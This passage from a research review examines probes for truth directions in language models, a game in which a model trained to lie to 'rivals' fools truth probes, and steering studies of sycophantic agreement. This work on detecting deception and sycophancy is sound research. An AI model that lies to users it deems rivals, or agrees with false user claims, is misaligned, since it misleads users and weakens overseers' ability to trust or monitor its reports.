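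Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the failures on negation came from the model or the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. All four failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which suggests that the failures came from the model. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so these results show that the direction stopped reversing without showing that it became reliable.

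The researchers also checked that the probes were not creating the distinction. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 on animal statements, but when they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Probes trained on single statements also worked on questions paired with an answer and on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". On three of the topics, they did better with "and" than with "or". On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt hardly affected the probes, so they seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the general truthfulness of the text.

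As a practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. This filtering is useful, but much less accurate than the near-perfect separation of simple true and false statements.

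### Adding context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied how the truth direction changes when a relevant passage comes before the statement. They told each of four models either to support a statement or to refute it, with and without the passage, and recorded the activation just before the reply. A statement's "truth vector" is the activation for the true reply minus the activation for the false one. They then measured how much the passage rotated this vector and changed its length.

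In early layers, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. They came closest together in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but never coincided, and then either stayed that close or moved apart again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training had the largest effect. In Llama's last layer, they rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did. Context usually lengthened the vector too. The researchers measured it at 1.01 to 1.34 times its length without context in the same layer, depending on the dataset. In the two larger models, relevant passages differed from random ones mostly in how far they rotated the vector, and in the two smaller models, mostly in how much they lengthened it.

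These measurements are less informative about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. The vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one, so the true/false label only sets its sign. Because the label sets the same sign with and without context, the angle between the two vectors would be the same even if every label were wrong. The angle measures how context changes the difference in activations between telling the model to support a statement and telling it to refute it.

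Two other tests by Adarsh and colleagues do use the labels. Linear probes distinguished true replies from false ones, most accurately in the middle layers. With the best layer and strength, steering along a difference in means flipped almost all the replies in most datasets for every model except Qwen3-4B. But the models were following instructions about which reply to give, so neither test shows how they would have replied without those instructions.

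If context rotates the relevant direction, a fixed steering vector becomes less precise. After a 45-degree rotation, adding the old vector moves the activation along the new direction by only 71% of the vector's length, and by the same amount at right angles to it.

### Allies and rivals

A probe trained on cases where a model always tells the truth can make reversed predictions when the model lies, much as probes trained on plain statements do on negated ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes every time, so the letter alone does not reveal the answer.

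In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either, and nothing in its training data can settle which. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With rivals the two are always opposite, which means that for any probe

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

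A probe that scores close to 0 as a truth detector still carries information about the truth, because it ranks rival conversations almost perfectly in reverse. Two other studies had reported average scores of about 0.37 for probes applied to deceptive or retrained models. Jayabahu did not rerun those studies, but the game shows that a low score is not enough to conclude that such a model has learned to hide what it knows.

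The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probe directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would have been −1 if the probes trained on both were the ally-trained probes with the sign reversed.

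The mixed probes had twice as many training examples, some of them from rivals, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would also have no labelled lies to train on. And since the prompt contains the flag's value, the probe may just be detecting a copy of it.

Jayabahu tested this last possibility by making the model compare the lengths of two queues to work out the value. In an instructed version of Gemma, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the probe could detect a stated flag by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. But this version of Gemma lied to rivals only some of the time, so the test did not reproduce the main result for an inferred value.

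A probe can have high held-out accuracy and still have this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on allies with differently worded instructions. On one set of conversations, both classified held-out allies perfectly, but on rivals from the same set, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Steering with the two directions

The probe that better detected the true value was generally worse at changing the answer. Jayabahu added each direction to the activation just before the model's reply and expressed the amount added as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

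The mixed direction had no clear effect at doses of up to about 9% of that length. The Gemma model trained to lie kept lying to every rival. A version that had only been instructed to lie told rivals the truth 21% to 23% of the time at every dose.

Steering at doses up to 1.37 times the typical length did change the instructed model's answers. When the flag was 1, the model told rivals the truth 42% of the time without steering. Across positive and negative doses, this rate ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with the direction from allies alone. In the model trained to lie, the mixed direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

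These figures come from layer 32. At layers 8 and 16 the two directions were nearly identical and had similar effects, and at layer 40 neither had much effect. At layer 24, with doses near or above the typical length, both directions completely controlled the answer but not its honesty. A positive dose made the model answer 1 to every rival, which was truthful when the flag was 1 and false when it was 0.

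Adding the same vector every time can push the model towards one answer, which makes truthful answers more common for one value of the flag and rarer for the other. So even a large effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent the truth. Marks and Tegmark's results have a milder form of this problem, because a vector that made the model more likely to say TRUE would also produce them. But they steered at the end of the statement rather than just before the answer, so a simple preference for one word is less likely to be the explanation.

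Jayabahu found both directions with logistic regression. A difference-in-means direction from the same mixed conversations might have steered better, as such directions did in Marks and Tegmark's 13B model.

### Do correct answers form clusters?

The probes so far show only linear separability, but Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *CLUE* that correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems form clusters. For each solution, they measured the change in a model's activations by subtracting those at the start of its written reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. They averaged this change over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. They classify a new solution as correct if its change is closer to the average for correct solutions.

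The method uses labels to compute the two averages and does not look for clusters, although its name stands for "Clustering and Experience-based Verification". With one layer, picking the closer average is the same as using a linear probe along the difference in means, and averaging the distances over many layers changes this only slightly. The evidence for clusters comes from PCA plots, in which the two classes overlap in early layers and form compact groups in the last layer.

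Liang and colleagues also found that the distance between the two averages grows with depth. But activations also get longer with depth, and in Jayabahu's Gemma model their typical length rose from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. So a growing distance means better separation only if the spread within each class grows more slowly.

The method's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, looks similar for both models tested, but it means different things:

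| Model and test | Solutions that were correct (%) | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label (%) | Accuracy of CLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 80.9 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 85.2 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.7 |

For the weaker model, CLUE is far more accurate than guessing. For the stronger model, it is only about two percentage points better, though it recognises 50% to 70% of the wrong solutions, and guessing "correct" every time would catch none. On questions from law, finance, physics and other fields, it is about 60% accurate for both models.

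Some of this separation may reflect difficulty rather than correctness. The researchers drew their examples at random from a large pool of problems. Correct solutions come disproportionately from easy problems, so the two averages probably differ in difficulty too. A second experiment avoids this by comparing 64 solutions to the same problem. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, a majority vote among all 64 was right on 56.7% of the problems, and a vote among the 16 closest to the "correct" average was right on 70.0%. This is a real gain within problems, but it amounts to only four of the test's 30 problems.

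The same ranking barely helped two models trained without reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate correct solutions does little to make it represent wrongness, whereas reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers. There were only two models of each kind, so other differences between them could explain the result equally well.

### Could wording explain the separation?

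Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found similar separation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision to fit on a home graphics card. The main test paired one correct and one incorrect answer to each question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. At the best layer, linear probes distinguished the correct answers from the incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.915. Small neural networks did at most 0.01 better. The two classes also separated visibly in PCA and t-SNE plots, and the distance between the class averages grew faster than the spread within each class. CLUE lacks this last comparison.

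Correct and incorrect answers probably form loose groups in these activations. But the answers came from the benchmark, not the models, and a benchmark's correct and incorrect answers can differ in style. In TruthfulQA, for example, correct answers may more often be cautious or deny the question's premise. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by style without detecting whether any particular answer is true.

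The study's results on another dataset, HaluEval, are a reason to take this seriously. HaluEval pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones that a GPT-style model wrote. The linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.997, but a simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention is more focused when the accompanying passage supports the answer. The first layer has done almost no processing, though, so differences in answer length or in words shared with the passage seem at least as likely an explanation.

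The perfect scores on a fourth, synthetic dataset are also weak evidence. It contains 200 true items built from only 78 facts, and the researcher split the data by class rather than by fact, so the same fact could appear in both the training and test sets.

A word-counting classifier trained on the same answers, like the one that separated the test-awareness prompts almost perfectly, would show how well style alone separates correct from incorrect answers. Testing a probe on a different dataset, which Aiersilan names as the next step, would also help. Marks and Tegmark's results are less open to the objection, since their statements share a template and their probes worked on other topics. CLUE's results are more open to it, because long written solutions can differ in many ways. For instance, wrong attempts may be longer, and Liang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a classifier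 that uses only length.

### When a truth direction counts as a belief

Because a model has no use for winnings, its beliefs can't be measured by offering it bets, as economists do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which would mark a sentence as true or false and which the model would use, with other information, to produce its output. They give four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

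Accuracy is the easiest standard for a probe to meet, especially on simple statements. We can reasonably expect a model to know that Beijing is in China, so a probe for its beliefs should label that statement true. The standard is less clear on TruthfulQA, because if a model holds a common misconception, a good probe for its beliefs should label the misconception true, contrary to the answer key. Marks and Tegmark, like Bao and colleagues, acknowledge that accuracy also can't show whether a probe tracks truth or what most people believe.

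Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and "A and B" should never be more probable than A. AUROC cannot test this because it depends only on rankings. A probe could have a perfect AUROC on plain statements and on negated statements, yet give a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.8. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested coherence using probabilities from probes. Exact coherence was rare, but modest adjustments were generally enough to achieve it.

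Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects and contexts. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words is good evidence for it in the larger LLaMA-2 models, and the failures on negation are evidence against it in the smallest. Jayabahu's mixed direction is only partly uniform. For the inferred flag, a direction trained on two kinds of question worked on two others, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in later layers. But a direction trained on the stated flag had an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the inferred flag in one model.

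The evidence is weakest on whether models use the directions that probes find. Liang and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and Aiersilan did not intervene on the activations. Jayabahu could flip every answer by replacing the whole activation, which shows that the model uses something in it, but not necessarily the direction the probe found. Removing that direction was also inconclusive, because a new probe could still recover the flag perfectly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to activations. If a model acts on a belief, such as how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, a single number for that belief should predict its answers to several different questions.

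A belief-like direction would have to meet all four criteria, and most of the candidates do not. Jayabahu's mixed direction is accurate but has little influence on the answer, while the direction from likely and unlikely text is inaccurate even though it does influence the answer. The best candidate is Marks and Tegmark's difference in means, computed from city statements and their negations in the 13B model. It classified Spanish translations well and almost completely reversed the model's judgement of them. But this result covers only short, uncontroversial facts, with nobody in the conversation for the model to agree with or deceive.

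## Agreeing because the user is right and agreeing because the user said so

To tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, Vennemeyer and colleagues compare the user's claim (c), the model's answer (y) and the correct answer (y*):

| | The answer is correct (y = y*) | The answer is wrong (y ≠ y*) |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees (y = c) | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees (y ≠ c) | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

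They also vary whether the reply praises the user. They count all praise as sycophantic because nobody can look up whether it is deserved. To make this reasonable, they have the user claim to be, for example, a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, who wouldn't deserve praise for asking about 18 − 12.

The researchers count a question as known only if the model puts overwhelming and stable probability on the correct answer. They use nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight adapted from Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

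On such easy questions, the unsteered model almost never defers to a user who is wrong, so the sycophantic replies had to come from the dataset. The activations on these replies show how the model represents a sycophantic reply placed in its turn, which may differ from what happens when it generates one itself.

### Where the two agreements separate

For each behaviour and layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues compute the difference in mean activations between replies that show the behaviour and all other replies. They then find the direction that best captures what the nine datasets have in common, and compare these directions between behaviours.

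In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are practically the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. They start to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine is about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards they partly converge again. The direction for praise is nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

The AUROC shows the same change. In layers 5 to 15 it is about 0.6 to 0.8, which a direction could reach without distinguishing the two kinds of agreement. Suppose a quarter of the replies are sycophantic agreement, a quarter are genuine agreement and half are disagreement. A direction that detects only agreement ranks the sycophantic replies above all the disagreements and ties them with the genuine agreements, so its AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.83.

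The researchers' classification counts, which have this mix, confirm that early layers detect little besides agreement. These layers identify 99.8% of disagreements but sort only 53% of agreements into the right kind, compared with 93% in late layers. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen3-30B, the AUROC on the arithmetic problems exceeds 0.97, well above what an agreement detector could reach.

How well the two kinds of agreement can be separated depends heavily on the token. In layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC on arithmetic is 0.97 at the token that ends the reply and 0.68 two tokens earlier. On a set of factual claims, the corresponding values are 1.00 and 0.56. The distinction is therefore easiest to detect once the answer is complete, when the activation can reflect both what the model has just said and why.

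The same pattern of early overlap and later separation appeared in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B.

### Steering one kind of agreement

To find out whether the model uses these directions separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues add each one to the residual stream at a single layer and count the resulting behaviours on held-out questions. The current version of their selectivity ratio has a floor:

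selectivity = change in the target behaviour / max(1 point, largest change in another behaviour)

A 5-point change in the target and a 0.05-point change elsewhere give a selectivity of 5 with the floor, compared with 100 without it.

The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers. The last column is the share of layers where the target moves by at least 3 points and selectivity is at least 3.

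| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target | Largest other change | Share of selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
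| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 0.63 |

When steering sycophantic agreement, the average change in the target is about 16 times the average side effect in Qwen3-30B, 13 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 times in Qwen3-4B. Steering is least selective for genuine agreement in Llama, where the ratio is 3.4. These averages include early layers, where steering does little. In Qwen3-30B, the effects first appear around layer 20, after the two directions have begun to diverge.

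The starting rates make this test easier to pass than it seems. Users are right in half of the conversations, and the unsteered model agrees with all of those users and almost none of the others. Genuine agreement therefore starts at its maximum of 50% and sycophantic agreement near 0%, which is why the researchers subtract the genuine vector and add the sycophantic one.

A vector that makes the model agree with everybody would look perfectly selective for both behaviours. Adding it would raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at 50%, its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement at 0%. The two actual vectors are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so they can't both be this vector, but each could still contain a general push towards agreement. Reversing the signs would be a better test, because subtracting the sycophantic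 vector could then lower genuine agreement.

The praise results are more convincing on this point. Steering towards praise could have lowered genuine agreement or raised sycophantic agreement, but it did very little of either in the two Qwen models.

### Removing a subspace

As a further check, Vennemeyer and colleagues remove everything in the activation that lies along one behaviour's directions. They collect that behaviour's vectors from all the datasets and turn them into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. The activation becomes

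h̃ = h − UUᵀh

where UUᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace that these vectors span. They then score h̃ along the original direction for each behaviour.

Removing the sycophantic subspace reduces the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to roughly chance, between 0.44 and 0.55. This drop is inevitable because the sycophantic direction lies inside the removed subspace, so a dot product with it has almost nothing left to measure.

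Sycophantic agreement remains detectable in later layers after the researchers remove the *genuine* agreement subspace, which is more informative. The same removal makes it somewhat less detectable in layers 1 to 10, as expected if both kinds of agreement share a signal there. Removing the praise subspace affects detection of neither kind of agreement. The researchers also remove the other two behaviours' subspaces from each steering vector, and steering with the remainder still changes the target behaviour selectively. But that test keeps the same starting rates, so it could still miss a push towards agreement.

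### Could the directions combine agreement and truth?

The two kinds of agreement differ, by definition, in whether the answer is true, and Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction at the end of statements much like these. A model might therefore represent whether it agreed and whether the answer is true, with no separate representation of deference. Suppose one entry of the activation represents agreement and another represents truth, with a strength of k:

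| Reply | Agreement | Truth of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +1 | −k |
| Genuine agreement | +1 | +k |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | +k |
| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −k |

With equal numbers of each reply, subtracting the average of the other three from the average sycophantic reply gives a direction proportional to (1, −k). The genuine direction is proportional to (1, k). The cosine between them is

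(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

which is the formula that described plain and negated statements in the previous section. If truth is almost absent, with k = 0.07, the cosine is 0.99. If truth is nearly as strong as agreement, with k = 0.93, it is 0.07. These are the values in the early layers and at layer 25, so a truth signal that grows with depth would be enough to produce them.

The other results follow too, which can be checked with k = 1. Along (1, −1), sycophantic agreement scores 2, genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement score 0, and correct disagreement scores −2, so the AUROC is 1. The genuine direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1), so removing it does not change the sycophantic score.

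Steering can even be selective, changing how often the model agrees when the user is wrong but not when the user is right. Let the first coordinate represent agreement and the second truth. When the user is wrong, the model can agree falsely at (1, −1) or disagree truly at (−1, 1), and the sycophantic vector points from the true disagreement to the false agreement. When the user is right, the model can agree truly at (1, 1) or disagree falsely at (−1, −1), and steering along the vector makes neither more likely than the other.

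These points are consistent with the finding that the behaviours can be steered separately, but they make that finding weak evidence for a dedicated sycophancy mechanism. The direction can't represent only falsehood, because incorrect disagreements are also false. But it could be a mixture of two general features, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation between sycophancy and honesty open. A useful control would be to score false answers that no user had suggested. It would also help to test claims that have no truth value, or cases where the user's opinion can be tracked through the model separately from the answer.

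### Harder questions

Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the steering test on TruthfulQA questions with a user's guess attached. One user asks what is underneath the Denver airport and suggests a secret military base. They did not filter these questions for what the model knew. Before steering, 49.8% of the outputs agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. The researchers steered layer 46 of Qwen3-30B with the vectors multiplied by 32, rather than by 4 as before:

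| Vector | Multiplier | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Change in genuine agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic | +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine | −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine | +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Selectivity is 4.5 for the sycophantic vector and 2.9 for the genuine one. An earlier version of the paper, without the floor, reported 25.7 for the sycophantic vector on the same data. With 2,451 questions, a change of 0.1 to 0.2 points is only two to five outputs, so a ratio with that change in the denominator means very little.

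The effects are far smaller than on the simple questions. Subtracting the vector would leave nine in ten of the sycophantic answers in place. The missing filter may be part of the reason, because Qwen may agree with a misconception it has learned, and a vector that reduces deference should not change that answer. The natural wording probably also makes the estimated vector noisier. Another possible reason is that layer 46 comes after the point where the two directions partly converged again.

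Yet this test is better in one respect, because both behaviours start with room to rise or fall. If the sycophantic vector pushed the model towards agreement in general, adding it should have raised both, but it raised genuine agreement by only 0.1 points. Genuine agreement was rare to begin with, though. Subtracting the vector cut sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2, but relative to their starting rates the cuts were 9% and 3%, a less marked contrast.

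The researchers also tried SYCON-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which the user assumes something false or keeps pressing a false belief. They learned the vectors from labelled responses to the benchmark itself. Adding the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine vector. But steering was hardly selective in how often the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic vector and 0.10 with the genuine one. Neither measure covers agreement with users who are right, so the test can't show whether steering leaves that agreement intact.

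A vector built without separating the two kinds of agreement can affect both. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) subtracted the average activation for agreement from the average for disagreement in Llama-3-8B. Adding the resulting vector reduced sycophancy, but it also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

### Facts and opinions

If sycophancy directions were only agreement plus falsehood, they should not carry over to matters of opinion, where no answer is false. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this in two models. The user pushes back in the same way in every conversation, after the model has either corrected a false claim (in factual conversations) or taken a neutral position (in opinion conversations). A reply is sycophantic if the model abandons its position.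 The models wrote these replies themselves, whereas the replies in the previous experiments were scripted.

The researchers balanced each dataset at 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, and trained logistic regression probes on the final activation. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Training data | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
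| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, each probe does almost as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. The difference-in-means vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either vector steers either kind of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the cosine similarity is −0.11. The vector built from opinions changes the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points across the range of steering strengths, while the vector built from facts changes it by 19. For factual sycophancy, the facts vector changes the rate by 22 points and the opinions vector by 11.

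So in Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy share something that falsehood can't explain. It might be deference or something shallower, such as the phrasing of a retraction. Llama's result is more compatible with truth contributing to the factual direction, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the starting point is a correction or a neutral answer.

In Llama, one linear probe trained on both kinds detects both with an AUROC of 0.92, even though probes trained on only one kind do not transfer well to the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can include evidence for both kinds. One good sycophancy probe therefore does not imply that the model has only one sycophancy direction.

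Baez and colleagues also found that the direction that best separates sycophantic from other replies accounts for 0.1% of the activations' variance in Gemma and 84.7% in Llama. If these figures are reliable, a method without labels might find sycophantic replies as a group in Llama but miss them completely in Gemma, even though the probes are at least as accurate in Gemma. They did not test this by searching for clusters, and the clean separation in their plots is not evidence for it, because a flat boundary can usually separate any labels when there are at most 2,000 examples with 4,096 entries each.

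Steering the two kinds of sycophancy separately helped somewhat. With one combined vector in Llama, the researchers could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies stopped fitting either label. With two vectors and two adjustable strengths, they reached 9% and 7%. Some improvement was almost inevitable because, with equal numbers of examples, the combined vector is the average of the two. Adding it is the same as adding both vectors at equal strengths, which the two-vector method also allows. The drop from 14% to 7% shows that equal strengths were a poor choice for opinions.

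### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

The residual stream sums the output of every earlier component, so a vector that fails there might work on the output of a single component. Each attention layer has many heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens in different ways. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and individual heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models TruthfulQA questions, challenged the answers with a phrase such as "are you sure?", and looked for correct answers that became incorrect.

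In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs. Yet steering with these probes did not reduce the share of correct answers that Gemma gave up, and in Llama it helped much less than steering selected heads:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
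| MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Selected heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, which would make the improvement in Gemma about four answers. Random directions also helped in Llama, so the fairest comparison for that model is 42.7% against 25.0%.

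The residual stream may also be a better place to steer than these results suggest. Genadi and colleagues steered with logistic regression weights, which had much less effect than the difference in means in Marks and Tegmark's smaller model. The probe accuracy of 99.6% may also be weak evidence that the probe detects deference. In Genadi and colleagues' examples, a sycophantic reply begins by apologising for the first answer, so a probe could succeed by recognising an apology. The attention heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's challenge and the model's apologetic words.

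The study offers some evidence that sycophancy is more than falsehood. The researchers compared their sycophancy directions with "truthful" directions, which they found by applying the same method to factual accuracy. The average cosine similarity between the two was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 most informative attention heads. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often it gave up a correct one. Steering against sycophancy made it give up correct answers less often but didn't make its answers more accurate.

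*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows the user's opinion through the model before it answers. The researchers used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. They copied activations at the last token from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer.

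The control swaps the letters of two options and leaves the user's opinion out of the prompt. The model's answer also changes from, say, D to B, but only because B is now correct. A layer that matters both with and without the opinion is probably involved in choosing an answer, while a layer that matters only with the opinion is probably involved in deferring to the user.

In the control, copying had almost no effect before layer 17. When the prompt included an opinion, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases the retrieval. A small set of early heads carries the opinion. Probes on the output of these heads could decode the option the user had named but could not reliably decode the correct one. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic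 agreement and barely changed accuracy on prompts without an opinion.

This is better evidence for a distinct "because the user said so" pathway than any of the directions, since it separates the user's opinion from both the truth and the final answer. Eight of the ten most influential heads were also in the top ten for questions without lettered options. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

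But not all sycophancy uses this pathway. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming an alternative, a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted another. Genadi and colleagues used a similar challenge in their experiment, so the heads they steered may not be the ones that carry the user's stated opinion.

### The effect of alignment tuning

Companies first train a language model to predict text and then train it to be a helpful assistant, a stage often called alignment tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after this stage, testing seven kinds of misleading cue in five model families. The cues include an answer suggested by the user, irrelevant facts, examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier turn in which the model seems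 to have already answered.

The researchers' two classes are cases where the model gave up a correct answer to follow the cue and cases where it kept the answer. The cue is always wrong, so its truth can't distinguish the classes. The researchers recorded the activation before the model answered. When the cue was a user's suggestion, directions learned on three datasets had average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on a fourth. This is clearly above chance but well below the near-perfect scores for completed, scripted replies. The researchers' setting, though, is closer to what someone would need to predict deference before it occurs.

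In four of the five families, models followed cues only 0.2% to 4% as often before alignment tuning as after it. Qwen2.5 followed them more often before tuning. This might be because its developers had used tuned models to filter and partly generate its training text.

An untuned model could represent the distinction without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues ran the untuned models on the same prompts and tried to predict which ones the tuned model would get wrong. Some of these questions may just be harder, so they repeated the test with the cues removed and subtracted the resulting AUROC. With Qwen excluded, the remaining advantage was only 0.01 to 0.09 averaged over all the cues, but 0.17 for users' suggestions. So these models apparently represent an explicit suggestion to some degree before they are tuned to follow it.

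OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, which show when the change happens. The share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first tuning stage, in which it learns to imitate example responses. The directions after that stage had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model. The largest change in this model came before training on human preferences, which is often blamed for sycophancy.

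Subtracting the directions restored 7% to 20% of the lost answers, at strengths that preserved at least 90% of the answers the model had kept. Random directions restored under 5%, so the subtracted directions have a real effect, but most of the errors remain.

Different cues also had different directions. A user's suggestion and the model's own apparent earlier answer both pull the model towards an option, but the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. Steering with one cue's direction still often helped against another cue. In Llama, directions from other cues restored 21.9% of lost answers on average, compared with 29.2% for a cue's own direction. These figures come from a higher steering strength, chosen to restore as many answers as possible. Vectors that point in different directions can apparently have similar effects on behaviour.

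### Vectors that were not made for sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, provide a more extreme example. They took ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, each computed by subtracting a model's normal activations from those recorded while it played the role. These vectors were made without sycophancy labels, although the researchers used sycophancy data to choose how strongly to apply them. They compared the role vectors with a targeted vector, the difference between the mean activations for sycophantic and honest answers to about 2,000 questions.

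The test presents a user's opinion on a philosophical question and two possible answers, one of which matches it. The main measure is the log probability of the matching answer minus that of the other. The table also gives the change in how often the model prefers the matching answer:

| Model | Vector | Change in log-probability difference | Change in sycophancy rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
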